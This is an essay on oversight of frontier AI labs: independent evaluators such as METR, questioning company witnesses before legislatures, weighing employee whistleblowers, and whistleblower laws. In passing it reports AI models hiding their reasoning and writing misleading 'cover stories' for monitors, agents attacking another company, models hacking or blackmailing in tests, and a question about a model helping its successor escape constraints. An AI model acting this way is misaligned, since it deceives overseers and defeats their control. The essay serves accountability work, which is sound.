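Anthropic improved the terms in October. It gave six METR staff company computers, office space and almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team had. It also gave up any veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), but kept the right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see how much was missing, but could not judge most of the best evidence for themselves.

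Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is very hard to achieve while developers control access, because a developer that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewer back.

Personal ties are another problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but a government that hired it could ask which members of each team have them and keep those people off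 the review.

METR's published work is fairly good evidence that it doesn't simply say what Anthropic wants. It called two of the company's arguments inadequate and found that a warning threshold might already have been crossed. However, in all four reviews of Anthropic's risk claims discussed above, it accepted the company's conclusion about catastrophic risk. That conclusion may have been right each time, or an evaluator that needs to be invited back may find it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion. A review in which METR rated a risk higher than the company did would help to distinguish these explanations.

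An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. More evaluators would help only if they could see the same evidence and were free to disagree in public.

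A law could remove most of the developers' control. It could give approved evaluators a right of access, let them choose which incidents and dates to examine, and require a company to tell the government why it ended an evaluator's access. It could also protect employees who speak to evaluators. That protection matters more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that one of them linked to communications with METR. The law could also require evaluators to give the government an unredacted copy. Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. It is reasonable to withhold the evidence from the public for that reason, but not from a regulator that can keep it secret.

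## Questioning company witnesses in legislatures

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic refused to show the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee the evidence it had removed from METR's November report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had written a week earlier to ask about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company that the material was too commercially sensitive to share. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

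Byrne at least got a clear written refusal, with a reason, within a week. Legislators often get less from a public hearing, partly because of choices they make before it starts.

### Choosing the witness and the setting

A policy director can tell a committee which rules the company would accept, while a company scientist can describe what happened in a test, including how many attempts it took and what surprised the team. Companies usually send policy staff, who know how to avoid saying anything new. A committee that needs both kinds of answer can ask for both people and seat them together, so that neither can defer a question to an absent colleague.

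Most committees first invite a witness to attend. A subpoena, which orders the witness to attend, is slower and may lead to a court case, but threatening to issue a subpoena is often enough. UK select committees can also summon witnesses, though they have little power to punish a refusal. Dominic Cummings, a former political campaign director, refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The Commons found him in contempt and admonished him the following year, but he still did not attend.

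US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a congressional committee about something material, even without an oath, so swearing in a witness adds only the risk of a perjury charge. Neither law is much use against insincere forecasts and opinions, because it is very hard to prove that a witness did not hold them.

Committees can use closed sessions to ask about trade secrets and security flaws, but nobody outside the room can then contradict the witness. Written questions are useful for figures that a witness is unlikely to remember. They also give the company's lawyers time to edit the answers, so a committee should ask the company to name who supplied each fact.

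### What witnesses have to declare

The US House of Representatives has the most detailed rule. Witnesses from outside government must file a CV and say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or officer, of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject. They must also list any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments related to the hearing that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months.

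None of these disclosure requirements covers a witness's shares in their employer. A researcher can therefore omit $20 million in unvested shares, even though a chief executive has to declare a publicly known position. Senate rules require most committees to obtain a written statement from witnesses at least a day ahead, but leave financial disclosure to each committee.

In the UK, members of select committees must declare their own interests, but no Commons standing order requires witnesses to list their shareholdings, so a committee has to ask. It could send every witness the same short form, asking about shares and options in any AI company, when the witness can sell them, and any bonus that depends on a release date. The form should also cover holdings through investment funds, a need that became clear after the best-known AI hearing.

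### Sam Altman and the licence he proposed

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong". Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules he would write, and Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself.

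Kennedy then asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. In December 2024 he said that he had a tiny stake in the company through an old fund at Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, and had once held some through a fund at Sequoia Capital. These holdings were small, and his answer to Kennedy was true of shares in his own name, but senators had taken it as a sign that he had nothing to gain. A question about direct and indirect interests would have brought out the holdings through funds.

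The hearing was friendly. Altman had dined with dozens of House members the night before. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the "chummy" hearing showed how well such private events worked. She also objected to the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, saying it shifts accountability from elected officials to the companies that benefit.

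Congress never created the agency. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He asked for a single light federal framework because, he said, it would be hard to comply with 50 sets of state rules. The House soon passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. In June 2026 Altman returned to Washington and asked Congress to pay for testing rather than require approvals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

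People can change their minds in three years, and OpenAI's models changed a great deal in that time. A senator with the 2023 transcript could still have asked Altman what he had learned since then that made licensing a bad idea. If he had learned it from OpenAI's own tests, the committee could have asked to see them.

### Dario Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He asked for tighter security along the supply chain for AI chips and models, a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models, and money for research on how to measure them.

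Amodei's evidence on biological weapons is a good example for witnesses because he separated what his company had found from what he expected. Anthropic had studied the question with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI models at the time could supply some of the missing steps in making a weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from that finding and saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two to three years.

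That period ended in July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help with such weapons. This claim is weaker than saying the model could supply every step, so it does not settle whether the forecast was right. The subcommittee could have made the forecast easier to score by asking which test result would count as "all the missing steps". In September 2023 its two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for licensing advanced AI, but it also never became law.

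### The closed forums and the Lords inquiry

That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums". At the first, on 13 September 2023, Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other guests spoke to more than 60 senators, who could not question them directly. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The question was so broad that agreeing did not commit the companies to any particular rule. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and did not include licensing.

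Over the same months, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee collected public evidence on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. OpenAI told the committee in writing that training today's leading models would be "impossible" without copyrighted material. This was a useful admission about how the company worked, although OpenAI made it while arguing that the law allowed such training.

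In its February 2024 report, the committee warned of regulatory capture. It worried more about officials relying on a few companies for expertise and gradually coming to share their view than about bribery. It recommended safeguards against such groupthink and wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. The Lords took evidence from the big companies, but also from smaller developers, academics and publishers, some of whom could say where the big companies were wrong.

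### Jack Clark in the House

On 25 June 2025 Jack Clark testified to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists him as Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. He asked for strong controls on chip exports and more federal testing of models. About three weeks later, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China.

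Clark said he expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. He named a date, but "transformative" is vague enough that people will still be arguing about the forecast next year. At the same hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, suggested a classified government programme to measure how likely models were to escape control or help make weapons. That would make Congress less dependent on forecasts like Clark's.

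### Who came to New York

On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council met as a single committee for the first time since 2022 to consider ten AI bills. The main bill would ban the sale or use in the city of AI systems that lack third-party validation and require a "kill switch" that a person could operate, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026).

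Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team. The other three companies that attended sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer from OpenAI, Alice Friend from Google and Shane Cahill from Meta. All four witnesses testified under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, but the company did not attend. Julie Menin, the council's Speaker, said she would take it to court.

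Three former employees testified separately. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared remotely under subpoena.

Coxon and Turner mixed observations with forecasts in their evidence. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Coxon said AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". A committee can test that claim by asking a company for its code-review records. Coxon also thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, which no record can confirm. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". But he also said he had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a Pentagon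 deal, and that Google signed the deal while two senior policy executives were still evaluating them. Dated emails could confirm or refute that account.

### The Speaker's question

Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer began her answer with "I don't know". She added that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was "remotely acceptable". She also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). Dwyer replied that OpenAI's commitment to safety was what mattered.

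Cahill said he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him (BKReader, *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*). Stan (2026) reports in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that none of the four could put a number on the risk.

There is a good case that "I don't know" was honest. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of such a catastrophe, and the nuclear industry got into trouble by publishing figures that were too precise. Menin also didn't specify what would count as a catastrophe, by when, or whose models would cause it. Insiders who do give numbers are often talking about different events. A month before the hearing, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Coxon's "more likely than not" was about losing control,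 which might not kill anyone.

But the researcher's figure also shows that people inside the labs make estimates. Suppose 20 safety researchers at a company privately estimated the risk at between 1% and 30%. Its policy director could truthfully say that the company did not know the risk, and legislators would not learn about the estimates.

Dwyer gave the number candidly but evaded its implications. If even a 1% risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI trains only models for which it has an extremely strong case, someone at OpenAI must have judged the risk from its current models to be well below 1%. Menin could have asked who made that judgement and requested the written case for the model in training that day. "Commitment to safety" does not answer either question, and a company would claim it whatever the risk was.

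Graham was in a better position to help. Anthropic's August report had rated the risk from misalignment as low. The council could have asked him what probability "low" meant, and what his team would have had to find to raise the rating to "moderate". He could have answered both questions without predicting humanity's future. The Associated Press quoted him on broader themes that a policy director could have covered just as well, such as welcoming "smart regulation" and the need to work relentlessly on reducing the risks.

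Cahill's excuse is the easiest to prevent. A committee can send such a question a week ahead and ask for the figure, the method and the name of whoever produced it.

### Other answers at the hearing

Menin also struggled to get a direct answer on who is legally liable when a model causes serious financial harm or death. "I don't know" would have been harder to excuse on this question, because companies employ lawyers to form a view on it. Friend said what is illegal without AI is still illegal with it. That doesn't settle whether the developer, the business using the model or the customer has to pay.

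Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, and why. NYC Public Advocate (2026) explains that legislators should aim for the level of regulation that companies resist most. The question is good because a company can't answer it by praising regulation in general. The case for aiming at that level is weaker, because a company may fight an expensive rule whether or not it works, so legislators need to check the reason it gives.

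### The House of Commons a week later

On 13 October Byrne's committee held a similar hearing in London. It had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic three weeks earlier and published some possible questions, such as whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)). Those questions were about what the companies wanted, so their policy staff could answer them.

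The order of witnesses was better than the choice of them. The committee first heard from Kokotajlo and three other independent AI researchers, immediately put their evidence to the companies, and finished with officials, including the director of the AI Security Institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Each group could respond to the one before, and the institute's director could correct the companies about tests his own staff had run.

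*AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic as witnesses. Turner says Larter was one of the two executives who never finished evaluating his 25 pages, and MPs could ask Larter directly whether that was true. Booth-Smith is a member of the House of Lords. Commons committees cannot compel peers to attend, but peers must register paid jobs and substantial shareholdings, so the public can find out more about his interests than about those of the other company witnesses.

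The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November 2026. It listed ten things missing from British law, including a power to access models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to stop a release. Anthropic's refusal to hand over the METR evidence 16 days later was a fresh example of the first two gaps.

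### Letters and compulsory demands

Members of the minority party in the US House cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena, so after the summer's hacking incidents, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote three letters on 10 August 2026. In one, they asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify under oath. Johnson had co-hosted Altman's dinner with House members in 2023. In the other two, they sent OpenAI and Anthropic 23 questions to answer by 24 August, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

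A company has to search its records to answer that, and a false denial could embarrass it badly if a transcript leaked. But the letters had no legal force. The federal law against lying to Congress covers committee investigations and probably does not extend to letters from individual members. The questions would have had far more power if a committee chair had signed the letters.

A regulator can compel answers when legislators can't. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can ask a court to enforce such demands. Its lawyers can question a witness under oath for hours, using the company's own documents, while a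 council member usually gets a few minutes.

The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive business practices, which is a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous. Its investigations are mostly confidential, but the law that keeps a company's documents from the public does not let the agency withhold them from Congress. A committee can therefore request the documents before it questions the company's executives in public.

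### Questions that separate evidence from opinion

Studying Graham's public statements is a useful way to prepare for a hearing. In July 2026 he warned that models could hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves, and he called for industry-wide safety standards (Revell 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). The warning draws on tests, so a legislator should ask what the testers told the model to do and how often it did each of these things. The call for standards is a policy preference, and Graham's view on it deserves no more weight than that of anyone else who has thought about the subject.

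| Subject | What the witness has observed | What the witness expects | What the witness wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous abilities | What is the most harmful thing you have seen an unreleased model do, and in how many attempts out of how many? | When will a model that anyone can download do the same, and what result would show that you were wrong? | Which test should the law require before release? |
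| Loss of control | When did a model last go beyond its limits, who noticed, and how long did it take? | What chance do you give a model of doing $1 billion of damage against its developer's wishes by the end of 2028? What is the highest figure a colleague has given you? | At what probability should your company have to stop training? |
| Safeguards | When did someone last stop a test or a release, and why? | Which safeguard is most likely to fail on your next model? | Who outside the company should be able to stop a release? |
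| This bill | Which of its requirements does your company already meet, and since when? | How would it affect your release dates and the value of your shares? | Which clause would you remove first? |

Committees should ask the questions in the first column first, while there is time to follow up. A company scientist who can't answer them may be the wrong witness. For a policy director, the best follow-up is "Did you see that yourself, or did someone tell you?" If someone told the director, the committee can ask for that person's name and invite that person to the next session.

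## Weighing employees who speak against their employers

Some employees of frontier labs criticise their companies in public, usually when they leave. They have inside knowledge, as the company's official witnesses do, and they often give up money or a job to say something the company doesn't want made public. That sacrifice is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, as with the General Electric engineers who resigned in 1976.

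Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). He had been at Anthropic for four months, and shares there start to vest after six, so he left with none (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He gave up the shares before speaking out, which is hard to explain if, as some sceptics think, AI companies warn of doom to advertise their products.

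Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. A warning that damaged only Anthropic could have made him richer, but he criticised both companies, and both stood to lose from stricter rules. His remaining shares are therefore a reason to believe him.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which an official who read only his posts could easily miss. He feared that the company would do so, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". His resignation was a judgement about where the race was leading, not a report of misconduct he had witnessed.

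### What an official should discount

Inside knowledge goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he can describe how its managers behaved while he worked there. But when he told senators in September 2026 about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, he was relying mostly on published reports, as any well-informed outsider would.

Former employees may also owe their old company confidentiality. If one of them describes a danger only vaguely, the official cannot tell whether a contract forbids sharing the details or there are none to share. A subpoena helps, because a private contract generally can't stop a witness from answering one.

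A former employee's new job can bring new interests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and could gain if governments made such benchmarks compulsory. He told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His new job is a small reason for caution about this claim. A larger reason is that he was reporting other people's opinions of a rival of his former employer.

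A grievance can lead a former employee to exaggerate, but a person whose correct warning was not acted on would have a grievance too. Governments can look at whether the critic still says anything good about the company. David Robinson, who quit OpenAI's safety team in October, wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes his view that labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy. His praise for his colleagues makes it harder to attribute his criticism to bitterness.

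Some employees risk much more than others by speaking out. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, the most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable vesting terms and considerable freedom to talk in public. Such a researcher can criticise an employer at little risk. A programme manager whom no rival is trying to recruit risks more, so the same criticism from the manager is better evidence of sincerity.

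### The staff who have nothing to complain about

Contented employees seldom ask to testify. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers, of whom 2% would be alarmed enough to speak out if the lab were careful and 20% if it were reckless. A committee that wanted three witnesses could find them as easily among the 10 alarmed researchers at a careful lab as among the 100 at a reckless one, so finding three would be almost no evidence that the lab was reckless.

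The committee would learn more by having an outside body choose 50 researchers at random and question them in confidence. About one of the 50 would be alarmed at the careful lab, and about ten at the reckless lab. Anthropic has surveyed its own staff for a risk report, but METR criticised the small sample, and employees may be franker with an outsider than with their employer.

Resignations also change which employees remain for governments to consult. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged frontier lab employees who put safety first to leave. If many of them did, the labs would lose the staff most likely to notice a problem and report it. Employees surveyed later could then seem less worried even though the company had become more dangerous.

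### From OpenAI's exit terms to *Musk v. OpenAI*

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and threatened to cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

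In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to create a way to reach the board and regulators anonymously, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

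That September, several former insiders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also thought that AI as capable as people at most work might arrive in as little as three years. Senators could have checked the claim about access controls at once by asking OpenAI for its security records, but the three years in his forecast don't end for another nine months.

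Former employees also took part in Elon Musk's lawsuit claiming that OpenAI, which he had co-founded, had abandoned its charitable purpose. In April 2025, 12 of them, including Kokotajlo and Adler, filed a brief arguing that the non-profit should keep control. One of the 12, Todor Markov, added a declaration that attacked Sam Altman's honesty. The judge needed to know that Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but this did not mean his claims were false.

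Lawyers don't cross-examine people for signing a brief, but they did cross-examine at least one of the signatories at the trial in spring 2026. Rosie Campbell, another of the 12, testified that OpenAI had moved away from research and safety towards products. Under cross-examination she said that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, Musk's company. Her answer helped OpenAI, the side she was testifying against, which makes the rest of her evidence easier to believe.

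Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The court therefore never decided whether the former employees had described OpenAI accurately, so neither the company nor its critics can fairly cite the verdict as a judgement on the employees' evidence.

### The July letter and the September resignation

According to Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter on 28 July 2026 asking the US government for regulation. More than 1,100 eventually signed. They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

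The letter was good evidence that the worry extended beyond people who had quit, but it could not show how common the worry was. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees and Google has far more, so most staff did not sign. But most staff at the larger companies don't work on frontier models. Signing was also much safer than resigning, because no company could easily dismiss hundreds of people for politely asking for regulation.

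Within two months, several chief executives were themselves calling for a slower pace, which made it harder to say who was dissenting. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog, quotes Dario Amodei as writing in September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, went further and replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

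Hubinger's reply is more useful to an official than Amodei's because Hubinger's team would be responsible for much of any such plan. He admitted a gap in his own work two months before his employer sold shares to the public. The official could ask him what a finished plan would contain and which parts Anthropic already has.

Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in 2026, described how one company handled one Pentagon contract and the 25 pages of advice he had sent about it. Far fewer people heard his account than heard Coxon's warning about an industry, but its narrower scope makes it much easier to confirm or refute.

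### Kokotajlo's test of a real slowdown

If executives and their critics both say they want to slow down, officials need a way to tell whether anyone has. Kokotajlo proposed one to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing down, a graph of their progress towards automating AI research would start to rise less steeply. He judged that they had not meaningfully slowed by then.

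A great advantage of this test is that nobody can pass it by publishing an essay. It also distinguishes a delay from a slowdown. Suppose some measure of how much research AI can do doubles every four months. A six-week delay would leave the measure about 21% below its old trend. If progress then resumed at the old rate, the trend line would shift six weeks to the right but keep its shape.

The test would be hard to run at present. The companies hold most of the data, and METR's study of Anthropic in October covers one month at one company, so somebody would have to repeat it at both companies for about a year. A line can also bend because chips arrive late or researchers run out of easy improvements, so even a clear bend would not prove that a company had chosen to slow down. But a line that kept rising as before would be strong evidence that the company had not.

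Another of Kokotajlo's suggestions would give a quicker answer. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting that share to about 10%. An auditor could check the share every month from the companies' computing records. The companies might relabel some research as safety work or product testing, so the auditor would need to see individual projects as well as the totals.

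His forecast warrants more caution than his test. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He used to forecast AI's future for OpenAI, but he has no access to its current models. A company scientist who has that access might reasonably give a very different number.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

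OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the specific violations.

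The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had reported in September on how hard the model might be to monitor. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access, and wrote that current employees were now "afraid to speak".

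Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni believed the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

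Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. People who have lost their jobs would rather be seen as martyrs than as rule-breakers, and a company that had just let its agents attack another firm would not want to appear to be punishing the investigators. Both could also be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine rule against employees it already wanted to fire.

Much of the dispute concerns facts that an investigator could check. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a record. METR should have its own copies of whatever Korbak sent, so the investigator would not have to rely on OpenAI for them. The most useful evidence would probably be how OpenAI treated other employees who had broken the same rules. If it usually gave a warning for similar breaches, the researchers' explanation becomes much more likely.

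Until someone examines those records, officials should be slow to pick a side. They should also expect to hear less from OpenAI's staff. Whatever the true reason for Korbak's dismissal, an employee who saw a security guard walk him out of the building may keep quiet about a real danger.

### November's reports of alarm

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the humans monitoring them.

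The number of sources is impressive, but readers can't tell how many worked on the models or how many were repeating the same colleague's account. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz nevertheless described the alarm as "nearly universal". Mills's earlier article does not support that, because two dozen people could be most of a small safety team or a tiny fraction of the staff at two large companies, and nobody had counted the employees who were not worried.

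On 30 November Amodei confirmed some of this. He disclosed the training delay of at least six weeks and, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the pause in general releases. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes of the training delay were to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary.

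These steps fit the employees' account, but Amodei did not confirm that the models were beyond anyone's control. He wrote that he believed people could build AI safely and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Some of the people who spoke to Mills apparently already believed otherwise. A legislator could ask Amodei what evidence would change his mind, and whether anyone on his alignment team thinks he already has that evidence.

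OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That is a smaller concession than Anthropic's, because "could" commits OpenAI to nothing. An official should ask for the requirements and the name of any model held back because of them.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 has protected some lab employees since January 2026. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees who report such a danger are protected even if the conduct behind it is legal. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

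The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni would probably have qualified, but Coxon might not have, since he worked on training models. The law protects these employees only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate, so it doesn't cover posting on X or talking to METR.

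The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors whatever their role. It would protect reports to federal agencies, Congress or managers about breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Like California's law, it would protect reports about lawful conduct, but without the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would also stop companies from making employees sign these rights away.

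New York City's proposal would pay informants a share of the fines that result from their reports. An employee who reported dangerous but legal conduct would earn nothing, because legal conduct isn't fined. The city could make the scheme cover more conduct by making more conduct illegal, as its bill requiring outside validation of AI systems would do.

| Law | Whom it helps | Who can receive the report | Lawful but dangerous conduct |
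| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Included if it creates a catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Included if the danger is substantial and specific |
| New York City's fine-sharing plan (proposed) | Informants whose reports lead to a fine | City authorities | Not rewarded |

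A reward gives the informant a financial stake in the company's guilt, but this matters less because the city would have to prove the violation before anyone was paid. The bigger weakness is that a reward would do nothing for an employee like Saunders, whose evidence concerned poor security that may not have broken any law.

Federal securities law may matter as much as any of these. It protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors, and Anthropic has been listed since 19 November. A scientist there who believes the prospectus understated a known danger can now report the misstatement, even if the danger itself is legal.

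### Checking what an insider says

An official should use a dissenter's account to find records, because the records can still be used if the dissenter turns out to be biased or mistaken. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and demanded documents on its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from what it published, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

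Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to produce documents, but his subcommittee heard Kokotajlo the day before, so the senators could not count on having them when they questioned him. The subcommittee would have done better to talk to him privately in August to learn which documents to ask for, obtain them, and then hold the hearing.

As with company witnesses, officials should ask for observations before forecasts. For each observation, they need the date, the model, who else was present and where the company would have recorded it. Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety shows why officials should also ask what the company does well. The answer may narrow the complaint, and a witness who can't think of anything may be too angry to be reliable.

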